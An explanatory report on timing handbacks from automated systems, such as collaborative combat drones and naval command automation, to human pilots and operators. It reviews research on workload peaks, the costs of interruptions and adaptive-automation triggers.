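# Timing Control Handoffs Around Workload Peaks and Critical Mission Events

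## Control handoffs, workload peaks and the question of timing

A control handoff is a transfer of a task, or of authority over it, between a person and an automated system, in either direction. A pilot who orders an uncrewed aircraft to search a valley hands off the search. If the aircraft later stops and leaves the rest of the search to the pilot, that is a handback, a handoff from the automated system to a person. Handbacks cause most of the timing difficulties because people can usually choose when to give work away but have much less control over when it returns.

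Suppose a fighter pilot leads three uncrewed aircraft. She has told one of them to follow a hostile aircraft and prepare to attack it. Another aircraft then crosses close to the target, and the software can no longer match either radar track to the one she approved. It cannot settle the identification itself, and it may not fire without her decision. Just then a missile is closing on her own aircraft, and she is turning hard, releasing decoys and watching her speed and height. Say that the missile will hit or miss within 20 seconds, and that the uncrewed aircraft will lose its chance of a shot in 40. (The figures are invented, but they will be useful later.)

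If the question reaches her at once, she is still evading the missile. She may not notice the question, may answer it badly, or may answer it well and lose track of the missile. If it comes 20 seconds later, she is free to think about it, but half the time has gone and the two radar tracks have moved on. If it comes later still, she has lost the chance to shoot, and the hostile aircraft may have fired at somebody else. The choice is awkward because the software has to make it at the start, before anyone knows how long the evasion will take.

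A takeover request is an automated system's signal for a person to accept a handback. Deferral means delaying the request until a better moment. The time budget is the time between the request and the deadline for the person to act, so every second of deferral shortens it. If nobody takes over, the system carries out the fallback behaviour its designers gave it, such as holding position or breaking off. The consequences of a late or missed response depend heavily on that behaviour.

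In its automatic mode, the Patriot air-defence system fires unless the operator intervenes. This is a much harsher default than in the fighter aircraft example, where a pilot who does not respond loses the chance to shoot. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, an undated draft chapter on people who supervise military automation, write that the Patriot operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision to fire. They judged that too short to sort out false radar targets and check whether an aircraft is friendly. A veto resembles a handback in that the operator has limited time to assess the situation and respond, although the operator never takes over the task.

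### Workload peaks and critical windows

Workload is the demand that current tasks make on a person's limited attention, memory and time. A workload peak occurs when that demand approaches or exceeds what the person can meet. Average workload is a poor guide to peaks, and a simulation close to the opening case quantifies the difference.

In *Reshaping Airpower*, Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020) modelled a fighter pilot who commands three drones against four enemy aircraft. They took task times and success rates from video of nine former military pilots who had flown such missions in a simulator. Each task in the model has a score for the seeing, hearing, thinking and hand movement it requires, and the model combines the scores of simultaneous tasks. Based on their reading of earlier work, they treat a total above about 60 as more than the pilot can handle effectively.

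The pilot's average over 30 simulated missions was 42.34, well inside the limit, but the total rose much higher at times in one mission traced in detail. It stayed between 40 and 42 while the pilot navigated and supervised the drones. It jumped to 61 when the attack began and a radio call arrived during it, fell to 32 as the attack subsided, settled, and then went over 60 again with the next radio call. Receiving a call scores only 6.6 on this scale. If the scores simply add, the attack alone would have kept the total in the mid-50s, and the overlap with the call pushed it past 60.

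A rule that only kept the radio quiet during attacks would not have prevented the later peak, because the pilot had already gone back to navigating and supervising when the call came.

Without drones, the modelled pilot's workload peaked at 47 and averaged 33.83, but an average of 3.78 of the four enemy aircraft survived, compared with 1.58 when she had the drones. Andrews and colleagues therefore thought that short spells of overload might be acceptable. Their results need some caution because a score of 61 only just exceeds the threshold of 60, which is itself a convention of the method. The radio calls also came from outside the team, and a pilot who hears a message has less to do than one who receives a task. Still, the model shows how a pilot with an acceptable average workload can have no capacity for another message at particular moments.

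A critical window is a stretch of a mission, such as a weapons engagement, in which a short lapse of attention can have severe consequences. Unlike in a workload peak, the person need not be busy. A pilot who watches a target for the last few seconds before releasing a weapon may have very little to do, and software that measured only her workload would interrupt her at that moment. During the missile evasion, the peak and the window coincide, which makes the case easy to recognise but perhaps a little too simple as an example.

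Workload peaks and critical mission events probably coincide often. Cummings and colleagues describe military operations as long periods of inactivity followed by bursts of action in which people must make urgent decisions. Performance matters most in those bursts, but they expected it to suffer because the operator suddenly has too much information and has to reorient to a new situation.

### How a handback differs from an alert

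Cockpits already interrupt pilots often. Task & Purpose, in *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots*, described a Collins Aerospace cockpit demonstrator that would warn of an incoming missile with a buzz, a signal on the control panel and another on the display in front of the pilot's eyes. Designers want such a warning to interrupt the pilot even at the worst possible moment, and its timing is straightforward because it concerns the aircraft she is already flying. She knows her height, her speed and roughly where the threat should be, and she has practised the response.

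She has much less to work with when a takeover request concerns the drone, because she gave it an order some minutes ago and has since been thinking about other things. To answer, she needs situation awareness of the drone's task, which Cummings and colleagues divide into perception, comprehension and projection. Perception means finding the two radar tracks on a display. Comprehension means working out which of them she approved and why the software has lost the match. Projection means judging where both aircraft will be by the time a weapon could arrive. A glance may be enough for perception but will rarely be enough for comprehension or projection.

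Meanwhile the drone keeps flying. At 500 knots it covers about two and a half kilometres in ten seconds, so the pilot's picture of its situation goes out of date as she assembles it. Her own task keeps changing too. If she turns away from a missile to deal with the drone, she comes back to a different situation and has to rebuild her understanding of that as well. A handback can therefore reduce her situation awareness twice, once when she turns to the drone's problem and again when she returns to her own.

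In the example, the drone keeps steering itself and only the decision about the target passes to her. This is still a handback, because authority over part of the task has moved. When it is unclear whether something counts as a handback, it is useful to ask who holds the task if the person does nothing. A pilot who ignores a missile warning is still responsible for her aircraft, but if she ignores a takeover request, nobody holds the decision until the fallback behaviour settles it.

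### Why the question is practical now

Until recently, fighter pilots directed drones mostly in simulators. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, a drone that often stands in for newer designs, as FlightGlobal reported in *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reported that an F-22 pilot gave high-level orders in early October 2026 to a YFQ-44A Fury, which the US Air Force intends to field. The Fury is one of the service's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous jets that are to fly alongside crewed fighters. Its onboard software interpreted the orders, then flew manoeuvres and performed simulated combat tasks to carry them out. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot commanded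 a single drone, and that crewed fighters had flown beside these drones during the summer without controlling them.

The orders in that demonstration went from the pilot to the machine, which is the easier direction. Stassis does not mention a handback, response times or any measure of the pilot's workload.

Handbacks will still happen, though, partly because the programme's rules require some decisions to return to a person. After a test in July 2026, in which a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target, the U.S. Air Force stated in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that the decision to release a weapon stays exclusively with a human operator. Whatever US policy on autonomous weapons permits in general, this programme has ruled out letting the drone decide, which would be the simplest way to avoid a takeover request. In the same statement, General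 Dale White, who manages major weapons programmes, says the aircraft can run through the weapon employment sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The pilot can therefore make some decisions early, in a quiet moment, but this helps her less when events fall outside those parameters, as they do when two radar tracks merge.

Industry has pictured a similar division of labour for some years. TWZ's October 2022 article *How fighter jet pilots could stop worrying* includes a Lockheed Martin concept in which drones largely direct themselves in the background unless certain tactical questions need an answer. The problem of timing arises when those questions come up.

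The Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready drones by 2032 and eventually 1,000, but it is unclear how many each pilot will command. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) notes past proposals ranging from three to eight. If each drone sent its pilot one query every ten minutes, three drones would produce a query every 200 seconds on average and eight would produce one every 75 seconds, with some arriving together. An experiment that Cummings and colleagues recount suggests that operators can supervise only a limited number of vehicles well, even when they don't have to steer them. Operators who gave high-level direction to simulated Tomahawk missiles performed significantly worse, and had poorer situation awareness, with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12.

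Trevithick's article mainly reports what Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said on 1 December 2026 at I/ITSEC, a conference on military training and simulation. Cropsey spoke of a "massive cognitive load" that was overwhelming operators in real time. He was referring to operators in general, so the phrase is not a finding about drone control. He was more conditional about the drones, saying that "we risk drowning people in the data" once everything is connected if the service is not careful. He wanted the decisions that reach a person in the heat of battle to be largely intuitive. He also said that operators need tools to deal with the load when it arises, which is the closest he came to discussing timing.

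The October flight showed that a pilot can direct such a drone from the cockpit, but the reports of it include no measurements of how the timing of a handoff affects the pilot. Cropsey's warning deserves attention as the judgement of an official who oversees development, but he offered no data with it.

### Three questions about timing

The proposal to "ask the pilot later" depends on three claims, and a reader could accept any one of them while doubting the others.

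The most basic claim is that the same request does more harm at some moments than at others. Researchers have tested this more than anything else in the field, mostly with people at desks and, for handbacks, with drivers in partly automated cars. Few have varied the timing of a handback during a weapons engagement. The general claim can therefore be well supported even though the size of the effect on a pilot under attack remains a guess.

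Even if timing matters a great deal, a machine may be unable to recognise a good moment for a handoff. Cummings and colleagues discuss using mission phases as a guide, since cruising and loitering are known to be light work for an operator of several drones, while the approach and bombing are not. But a schedule fixed in advance works badly when something unexpected happens, and it ignores differences between operators. Cummings and colleagues also considered physiological measurements, but found them noisy and highly variable between individuals, and thought the technology was not yet fit for operational use. Sensors may have improved since then, as the draft cites work from 2005 as recent. Even with better sensors, measuring how busy an operator is now would not show when the operator will be free.

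Whether the machine can afford to wait has little to do with psychology. Let *T* be the time from the moment the problem arises to the moment by which the pilot must have acted, and *d* the deferral. Her time budget is then *T* − *d*. If she needs *r* seconds to understand the drone's situation and *a* seconds to decide and act, waiting works only when

*T* − *d* ≥ *r* + *a*.

In the opening case *T* is 40 seconds. Suppose she needs ten seconds to understand and five to act. If the software defers the request for 20 seconds, until the missile has passed, she has 20 seconds left for 15 seconds of work. The real margin is probably less than five seconds, because *r* may well grow while the request waits, as the tracks keep moving and she comes to them straight from an evasion. If the evasion lasts 30 seconds instead, she has only ten seconds left for the same work, so the software can't wait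 for it to end, however accurately it measures her workload. The software has to interrupt her while the missile is still in the air, or hold fire and keep following both aircraft until she can look.

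## Laboratory experiments on when to interrupt a person

The calculation for the opening case included only the time the pilot needs to deal with the drone's problem. She also needs time to stop her own task and resume it afterward. Psychologists have studied this extra time closely, mostly in experiments with students at computers. Some of it comes from the switch itself, and some from forgetting where one was in the task.

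### The cost of changing tasks

Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, showed people a pair of characters and gave them two tasks. In one they judged whether the digit was odd or even, and in the other whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant. The task changed on every second trial (every fourth in the last of their six experiments), so participants always knew which task came next. They were still slower on the first trial after a change, and this extra time is called the task-switch cost.

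The slowdown from switching tasks shrank as the gap before the next pair of characters grew to 0.6 seconds, so people were evidently using the gap to prepare. But a large slowdown remained even when the gap was 1.2 seconds. Rogers and Monsell concluded that people can complete part of the switch only when they see something that belongs to the new task. Later experimenters have found some slowdown even after ten seconds of preparation, and they disagree about whether the old task lingers in the mind or people sometimes fail to prepare.

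A short warning before a takeover request should therefore save the pilot some time, but she can't switch fully to the drone's problem until she looks at it. The remaining delay is probably a small part of her difficulty. In the experiments it was gone by the second trial, and judging a letter requires no memory of what happened earlier, whereas a pilot who goes back to evading a missile has to recall what she was about to do.

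### How people lose their place

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, treat an intention as an ordinary memory, which fades unless the person keeps recalling it. Many earlier models of problem solving had stored goals like a stack of plates, with the right one always on top. Altmann and Trafton argued that modellers had adopted the stack as a convenience and that psychologists had come to mistake it for a finding. In their account, people act on whichever goal has the highest activation, a number that stands for how readily a memory comes to mind:

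*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*)

Here *m* is the activation, *n* is the number of times the person has recalled the goal, and *T* is the number of seconds since she formed it.

Suppose the pilot intends to roll out of her turn on a certain heading and recalls this ten times in four seconds. The activation is ln(10/2), or 1.61. Then the drone's question takes all her attention for 30 seconds. The number of recalls is still ten, but *T* has grown to 34, so the activation has dropped by 1.07 to ln(10/5.83), or 0.54. Another 30 seconds would lower it by only 0.32, to 0.22.

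The formula may understate the loss. It simplifies an equation that gives each act of recall its own rate of fading, and the simplification assumes that recalls are spread evenly over the goal's lifetime, which is not the case when a person is interrupted. For the same example, the full equation gives about −0.1 after the 30 seconds, and Altmann and Trafton set zero as the level below which a person can't retrieve a goal unaided.

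A competing goal can also displace a goal long before it has faded that far. While the pilot compares radar tracks, she forms new goals, which she has recalled more recently than the heading. If one of them has an activation of 1.2 and the heading has 0.54, she will tend to keep thinking about the tracks. Altmann and Trafton call the activation of the strongest competing goal the interference level. She could rehearse the heading more before she leaves it, but rehearsal takes time (the model allows one recall every tenth of a second), and a heavily rehearsed goal interferes with other goals later, when she no longer needs it.

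Altmann and Trafton tested this trade-off on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs while keeping track of several subgoals. A new goal arose about every seven seconds. At that pace, half a second of rehearsal was too little for the model to retain a goal, three seconds filled its memory with strong old goals, and one to two seconds worked best. People in their data spent about 2.4 seconds per goal, which leaves some time for using the goal as well as storing it. Altmann and Trafton claimed only rough agreement, which seems right given how many approximations the estimate involves.

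Once newer goals have overtaken an old one, a person needs a reminder to recall it. The reminder works only if she connected it with the goal before leaving the task, so it has to be in view both when she leaves and when she returns. A marker on the pilot's heading display would work, but not if the display had switched to the drone's radar picture and stayed there.

The memory for goals theory is still in use. Trafton and Harrison (2023), in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, extended it to prospective memory, or remembering to do something later, and fitted the extended model to data from a classic experiment.

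Longer interruptions should therefore do more harm, but each extra second should matter less. In the pilot's case, lengthening an interruption from 3 to 13 seconds lowers the activation by 0.44, and lengthening it from 23 to 58 seconds lowers the activation by about the same amount.

A warning should help if it comes some time before the interruption. Altmann and Trafton called this gap the interruption lag and thought people could use it to finish what they were doing or to link their goal to a reminder.

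The theory also gives a reason to wait for a breakpoint, the boundary between two steps of a task. A Tower of Hanoi player in the middle of planning must remember subgoals that the board doesn't show, and has to work them out again if she forgets them. At a breakpoint, a person has finished one step and can often read the next from a checklist or display, so she has less to remember during an interruption.

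### Long interruptions, warnings and reminders

Researchers usually measure the damage by the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the resumed task. *Task Interruptions*, a review of the field by Trafton and Monk, describes experiments in which Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis interrupted people for 3 to 58 seconds. The resumption lag grew with the length of the interruption, much faster between 3 and 13 seconds than between 23 and 58, as expected from the formula.

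Some earlier researchers found no effect of interruption length. Trafton and Monk reply that these researchers used fairly long interruptions, where the curve is already flat, and measured total time or errors over the whole task, which can hide a delay of a few seconds. The reply is plausible, but Trafton helped to write the theory, the experiments and the review, so evidence from another laboratory is useful. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), two psychologists who worked elsewhere, interrupted people who were carrying out solutions to the Tower of London, a related puzzle. Participants took longer to retrieve a goal when it had been suspended for longer, and also when the interruption was more complex. Elapsed time therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a complex interruption may leave less room for rehearsal, which would be consistent with the theory. A handback about a lost radar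 track is likely to be both long and complex.

The evidence on warnings is more mixed. Trafton and three colleagues gave some participants a pause between the alert and the interruption. Those participants rehearsed during the pause, mostly by telling themselves what to do next rather than what they had just done, and they resumed their task more easily. Trafton and Monk therefore advise people to take two seconds to decide on their next action before they turn to an interruption. But McFarlane and Latorella (2002), in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design*, note that Gillie and Broadbent found that letting people review their work before an interruption didn't necessarily help them recover it. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, cite an experiment by Miller in which training people to rehearse made them worse at a complex task,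 so in demanding work people may do better to use the pause for something else.

Reminders have to be conspicuous. In another experiment described by Trafton and Monk, a large red arrow sped people up, but a cursor left at the place of the last action didn't help. Both the arrow and the warning pause helped strongly in the first 20-minute session and much less by the third. People had evidently learned something between those sessions. To find out what, Cades, Trafton and Boehm-Davis gave everyone the same practice at the main task but interrupted some people more often. Interruptions became less disruptive only for people who had practised being interrupted. If the same holds in a cockpit, flying hours alone won't prepare a pilot for handbacks, and simulator training would need to include them.

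### Interruptions at breakpoints and in mid-step

Adamczyk and Bailey wanted to identify the steps in a task without relying on their own intuition. They showed 25 people screen recordings of three computer tasks and asked them to mark the boundaries between steps, first the broad ones and then the fine ones. Between 60% and 80% of the viewers agreed on where the boundaries fell. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best time to interrupt would be at a boundary most viewers had marked, and the worst would be in the middle of a step on which viewers disagreed.

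Sixteen students then did the tasks themselves. They corrected a document, watched a short video and summarised it, and searched the web for a professor's publication. Each student did each task four times: once without interruption, once with an interruption at a predicted best moment, once at a predicted worst moment and once at a random one. An experimenter watched the student's screen from another computer and sent the interruption by hand. The interruption filled the screen with a paragraph of news, and the student had to choose a headline for it immediately.

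Afterwards the students rated their experience from 0 to 5. Interruptions at the worst moments produced 56% more annoyance, 49% more frustration and 55% more time pressure than interruptions at the best moments. The paper's introduction instead describes the 56% as a reduction from the worst condition. The two descriptions can't both be right, because a 56% increase from the best condition is a 36% reduction from the worst. The students also judged the software 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments.

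The differences between the best and worst timing were large. Dividing the published test statistics by the square root of the sample size gives standardised differences of 0.93 for annoyance, 0.96 for frustration and 1.18 for time pressure, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 16 participants. The comparison with random timing is more relevant to designers, who would not deliberately choose the worst moment, but the evidence for that advantage is weaker because only the difference in time pressure was statistically significant.

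Timing did not significantly affect how long the students spent on the task or the interruption, or their resumption lag. Adamczyk and Bailey recorded events only to the nearest second, so they could have missed a short delay. The experiment shows that badly timed interruptions feel worse, but it doesn't show that people perform worse after them, and performance is what matters in a weapons engagement.

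Another problem with the video task is that the worst moment fell while the clip was playing, so the news paragraph covered the picture, and many students turned the sound down to read. They missed part of the video, which is a different harm from forgetting a goal. It may be closer to what happens to a pilot whose drone display covers her threat display.

Bailey then looked for signs that software could use to find a good moment to interrupt. Trafton and Monk report that he, Iqbal and a colleague related task structure to workload, measured by pupil size, and that he later built a tool with Busbey and Iqbal that automatically detects periods of high and low workload. The group recommended interrupting when workload is low. This goes a little beyond the breakpoint experiment, which compared moments in a task rather than levels of workload. Breakpoints and low workload often coincide, but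 a person can also have a low workload in the middle of a step, like the pilot about to release a weapon.

### McFarlane's four methods

Two of those three computer tasks paused while the student dealt with the news, and only the video kept playing. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, used a task that kept going, which makes his experiment more relevant to a pilot. He did the work at the US Naval Research Laboratory with warships in mind. On ships with the Aegis combat system, an identification supervisor updates the records of aircraft and ships on radar while superiors interrupt with requests for information.

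To explain the methods, McFarlane imagined an operator who steers an uncrewed aircraft while eight software agents search for news that affects its mission. Under immediate interruption, an agent interrupts the operator as soon as it finds something. Under negotiated interruption, the agent signals that it has something, and the operator decides whether and when to deal with it. Under mediated interruption, the agent goes through another program, which chooses when to interrupt the operator. Under scheduled interruption, the agents report at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes. Automatically deferring interruptions based on the operator's workload is a form of mediated interruption.

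McFarlane recruited 18 men and 18 women with a median age of 21, most of them through a mailing list for engineering students. They played a video game in which diplomats jump from an overrun embassy and the player moves a team of stretcher-bearers left and right to catch them. Each diplomat has to bounce on the stretcher at three places before he is safe, and the third bounce comes about 14 seconds after the jump. Saving one diplomat at a time is trivial, but 59 jumped in each four-and-a-half-minute trial, often in quick succession.

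The interruption was a matching task. A coloured shape appeared with two others below it, and the player had to pick the one that matched by colour or by shape, depending on an instruction that changed. Each trial had 80 matches, or one about every 3.4 seconds. A match covered the game completely, while the diplomats behind it kept jumping and falling. McFarlane told the players that the two tasks were equally important.

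Everyone tried all four methods, as well as the game alone and the matching alone, and McFarlane balanced the order across participants. After an hour of practice, they played two scored trials in each condition. In the negotiated condition, a blank match flashed for 0.15 seconds to signal a new one, and the player could open or hide the waiting matches at any time. In the scheduled condition, the software switched to the matches every 25 seconds.

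In the mediated condition, the software counted the diplomats on the screen as a measure of workload and held matches back while the count was high. It gave way once enough matches had accumulated:

| Diplomats on the screen | Matches that had to be waiting before the software interrupted |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 or more | 7 |

If four diplomats stayed on the screen, the first match would wait until the seventh arrived, roughly 20 seconds later. The player saw no sign that matches were waiting. Except in the negotiated condition, a player who was switched to the matches had to finish them all before returning to the game.

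### Results for each method

Players saved significantly fewer diplomats with every method than in the uninterrupted game. McFarlane's comparison of the methods follows. Two methods that appear together did not differ significantly.

| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomats saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Fewest key presses per diplomat saved | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |
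| Promptness of matches | Immediate | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Number of matches completed | Immediate, mediated | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Fewest wrong matches | All except immediate | Immediate |
| Players' preference | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

McFarlane gives one player's scores as an example. Out of 118 diplomats, this player saved 80 in the uninterrupted game, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 with immediate ones, 46 with mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones. The group's scores followed the same order, and the difference between immediate and mediated interruption was not significant.

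That last result weakens the case for automatic deferral. Holding matches back while the player was busy did not save significantly more diplomats than interrupting at once. Players did need fewer key presses per diplomat saved and made fewer wrong matches. But they made matches later than with immediate interruption, and not significantly sooner than in the negotiated condition, where they saved more diplomats. McFarlane's cautious statistical tests can miss real differences, so the mediated method may have had a small advantage that he didn't detect, but it was clearly not as good as letting players choose.

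Scheduled interruption hurt game performance the most, even though it reduced the number of switches. This was probably because about seven matches had built up by each switch, and the player had to clear them all while diplomats fell out of sight. Deferral carries this risk whenever several requests can wait at once. If eight drones defer their requests until the end of an engagement, the pilot could receive them all together.

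McFarlane recommended negotiated interruption overall, but immediate interruption where small differences in when the interrupting task starts are critical. This exception follows from the promptness scores. Players often postponed a match when they were allowed to. When they couldn't postpone it, they did it straight away, but they made more mistakes and saved fewer diplomats.

### Why the players chose better moments than the software

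The software measured workload but ignored critical windows, because it didn't account for how close the diplomats were to the ground, which a player could see. A player has time for a match when two diplomats are high in the air but not when they are about to reach the ground, yet the software treated these situations alike. It would even interrupt at once when the only diplomat on the screen was a fraction of a second from hitting the pavement.

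McFarlane reported his untested impressions of how people in the negotiated condition chose when to switch tasks. Some seemed able to keep track of the game in their heads. They waited for a gap long enough for one match, placed the stretcher where the next diplomat would land, did the match and came back in time. Others saved as many diplomats as they could until the screen was nearly empty, then worked through all the waiting matches, unaware of how many new diplomats had jumped in that time. Both strategies put the switch near a natural break in the game, and the first also prepared people to return to it, largely in line with memory-for-goals theory.

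The negotiated and mediated conditions also differed in more than who picked the moment. Negotiating players, unlike those in the mediated condition, got a signal when a match arrived and could drop the matches halfway to go back to the game. Mediating software with both features might have closed some of the gap, so the experiment can't establish that people always time interruptions better than machines do.

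The count of diplomats had another weakness. While a player did matches, the diplomats in the game behind them fell to their deaths. When the game came back, the screen was empty, so the software treated this as low workload and sent more matches. McFarlane didn't think this loop had affected his results much, but he warned designers about it. The loop could probably arise easily, because the count was most likely to reach zero when a player failed to save the diplomats. A player who saved everyone would have between three and four on the screen on average, which would usually put the count in the upper half of the scale.

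The same could happen in a cockpit. A pilot who has lost track of a threat may stop manoeuvring and talking on the radio, and software that estimates workload from her activity would then classify her as free. McFarlane suggested measuring how fast new diplomats jumped, which doesn't depend on how well the player is doing. The equivalent for the pilot would be to count the threats and tasks due in the next minute instead of measuring her current activity.

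### What this means for deferring a takeover request

The mediated rule depends on how many requests are waiting but not on how long each can wait. That was reasonable for matches, which had no deadlines and were all equally important. The rule fails in the opening case, where the drone has a single question and the pilot is evading a missile. Her workload would be at the top of any scale, so the question would stay in the queue until the evasion ended or six more arrived. She needs 15 of the 40 seconds available, so the request has to reach her by the 25th second, however busy she is. A rule for takeover requests needs to include that deadline, or at least compare the expected harm from waiting with the harm from interrupting.

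Adamczyk and Bailey proposed software that would normally hold a message until the user was available. For an urgent message, it would look for the best moment within a time limit that came with the message, and would use the least intrusive signal that the user would still notice. This helps only if there is a reasonably good moment within the time limit, and there may be none during 25 seconds of hard turning.

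Negotiation is appealing here because the pilot probably knows better than the software how long the evasion will last. A small light could show that a drone has a question and how much time remains to answer it. She could then wait if she expects to be free in eight seconds, or tell the drone to break off if she won't be free in time. Three of McFarlane's players independently suggested letting the software pick the moment by default and the person overrule it. McFarlane also cites work on naval command systems by Cook and colleagues, who found advantages in giving people explicit control over when automation takes on or returns tasks.

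But negotiation adds a small task. The pilot has to notice the light, judge the question's importance without having read it, and remember that it is waiting, all in the same seconds as the missile. The players who liked to choose also left matches late or undone, and if a pilot doesn't answer a drone's question, the drone uses its fallback behaviour. About half of the players ranked negotiation first, but five ranked it last, so it wouldn't suit every pilot.

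### From diplomats and headlines to handbacks

Most of the participants in these studies were young people at a desk, and losing a diplomat in McFarlane's game had no real consequences. His players had an hour of practice, whereas pilots train for years. Training may make interruptions less disruptive, especially if trainees are interrupted during it, but there is no reason to think it would reverse the ranking of the methods. The differences between tasks are a greater concern than the differences in training.

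The player can answer a match without knowing what happened before it, and the match is no harder after 20 seconds in the queue than when it arrived. In the earlier inequality, *r* therefore stays close to zero. A handback requires situation awareness, so *r* is larger and may grow during deferral. The game therefore understates the harm of waiting for the pilot. It also understates the harm of interrupting her, because a match takes the player away from the game for only a moment, while answering the drone's question would take the pilot away from her task for much longer. It isn't clear which error is larger, so the best balance between waiting and interrupting could lie on either side of the one McFarlane found.

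Resuming a task is also different when the situation has changed during the interruption. Memory-for-goals theory explains how people recover their earlier intention, which is still the right one in the Tower of Hanoi, but a pilot's intended heading may now point her at a second missile. McFarlane saw a version of this problem when players returned to the game. Some pressed keys frantically to save everyone and usually lost all the diplomats in the air. More successful players gave up most of the diplomats, concentrated on saving one, and gradually took on the rest as they recovered their grasp of the game. A pilot can't always choose which threats to ignore. None of these experiments automated a task, so they don't measure the drop in performance that can follow when automation hands a running task back to a person.

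The interruptions were also unusually frequent, at one every 3.4 seconds, a rate that three or four drones are unlikely to reach. Players who are interrupted that often come to expect it and adapt. McFarlane noticed that six players who first played without interruptions took their time over each move. Once matches could appear, they began moving the stretcher early, at some cost to their planning. A pilot who gets one request in ten minutes may not be prepared in this way, and might prefer a different method. McFarlane cites Zijlstra and Roe, who found that office workers took telephone calls immediately when calls were rare but began to postpone them when calls were frequent. He therefore wanted his own recommendations tested with fewer interruptions.

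McFarlane and Latorella describe an experiment in which Latorella had air traffic control interrupt airline pilots during descent and approach in a simulator resembling a Boeing 747. The pilots' procedures were about 53% more likely to contain errors when an interruption occurred, and they failed to tune the radio to the tower about 14% more often. Their performance also varied with the point in the procedure at which the interruption came and with how close they were to the ground. Interruptions therefore affect professional pilots too, and timing seems to matter for them as well. However, the interruptions were instructions about the pilots' own aircraft, which they knew how to carry out, and the pilots were not under fire.

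## Military simulator studies of transfers triggered by workload or tactical events

McFarlane's methods changed only when work reached the player, not how much there was. Software could also protect a busy pilot by doing some of her work. In the opening case, it might take over her radio and navigation while the missile closes, leaving her a little more capacity for the drone's question, and return them after the evasion. Researchers call this adaptive automation, meaning automation that takes on or gives up tasks during operation according to the person's state or performance, or the situation.

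Designers of control handoffs have to choose a trigger, the condition under which a task is transferred. The trigger determines when the transfer happens, so military studies of triggers are also studies of timing, although few compare different transfer times.

### Five kinds of trigger

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) lists five kinds of trigger for adaptive automation: critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, models of the operator, and combinations of these.

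A critical-event trigger switches automation on when a tactical event occurs. In *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski (2007) give the example of a "pop-up" weapon delivery, the start of which activates all of an aircraft's defensive measures. Such a trigger is fast, and planners can fit it to their tactics before the mission, but it covers only the events they foresaw. De Greef and Arciszewski point out that it also ignores how busy the operator is, so an idle pilot and an overwhelmed one get the same help. This is more serious for a handback, because a trigger tied to the merging of two radar tracks would send the drone's query to the pilot in the middle of her turn.

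A performance trigger activates when the operator becomes slower or makes more mistakes. It responds to the individual, but the software needs several responses from the operator before it can distinguish a decline from a brief lapse. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo put this lag at tens of seconds to many minutes, while the entire opening case lasts 40 seconds. Laboratory researchers often get more data by adding an artificial task and measuring performance on it, but a pilot under attack can hardly take on an extra task.

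Researchers disagree about using physiological measures, such as heart rate, pupil size or brain activity, to trigger automation. In their later chapter, *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski object that these measures lag because the body reacts to workload only after it has risen. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo thought physiology could trigger automation rapidly, though nobody had reliably shown that the sensors suited rugged field use. Both views can be right, since a signal that trails workload by some seconds may still be much faster than a count of mistakes. De Greef and Arciszewski also object that people who put in extra effort can show every sign of high workload while doing the job well, a problem that better sensors would not solve.

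A model of the operator estimates workload from the current tasks. Andrews and colleagues used one for the fighter pilot with three drones, and McFarlane's count of diplomats was a very simple version. These models require no sensors and can predict workload if the coming tasks are known, but they usually don't account for differences between operators.

Combining triggers makes errors in any one of them less damaging. Designers then have to decide what happens when the signals disagree, for example when the model predicts overload but the pilot is responding as quickly as usual.

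The operator could also ask for help. De Greef and Arciszewski doubted this would work at a workload peak, because asking is one more task that an overloaded person would probably neglect.

### Overload and critical range in the Dutch naval work

De Greef and Arciszewski, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, worked on the command centres of naval ships. The crew in these centres watches tracks, which are the system's records of nearby ships and aircraft. They classify each track by type, identify it as friendly, neutral or hostile, judge the threat and, if necessary, engage it.

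In their design, the machine always does the same work on every track, whether or not a person is doing it too. The operator and the machine each store their own view. At the lowest level of automation, the operator can look up the machine's view as advice. At the next, the machine also signals any difference between the two views. Above that, the machine's view takes effect unless the operator intervenes, and at the highest level it takes effect without notice. Shifting work therefore means changing the number of tracks at each level.

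The machine can take over a track with almost no delay because it has been assessing the track all along. The operator has to catch up when a track comes back. A list of differences between the operator's view and the machine's would at least show what had changed, and a drone could use something similar to help its pilot understand a question faster.

De Greef and Arciszewski distinguish two kinds of help. Global aiding relieves an overloaded operator by taking over the work whose loss least harms situation awareness. It should scale back when things become quiet. Local aiding concerns a single track that needs action soon. The operator need not be overloaded, but may have overlooked the track, fixated on another or put off a decision that has serious consequences.

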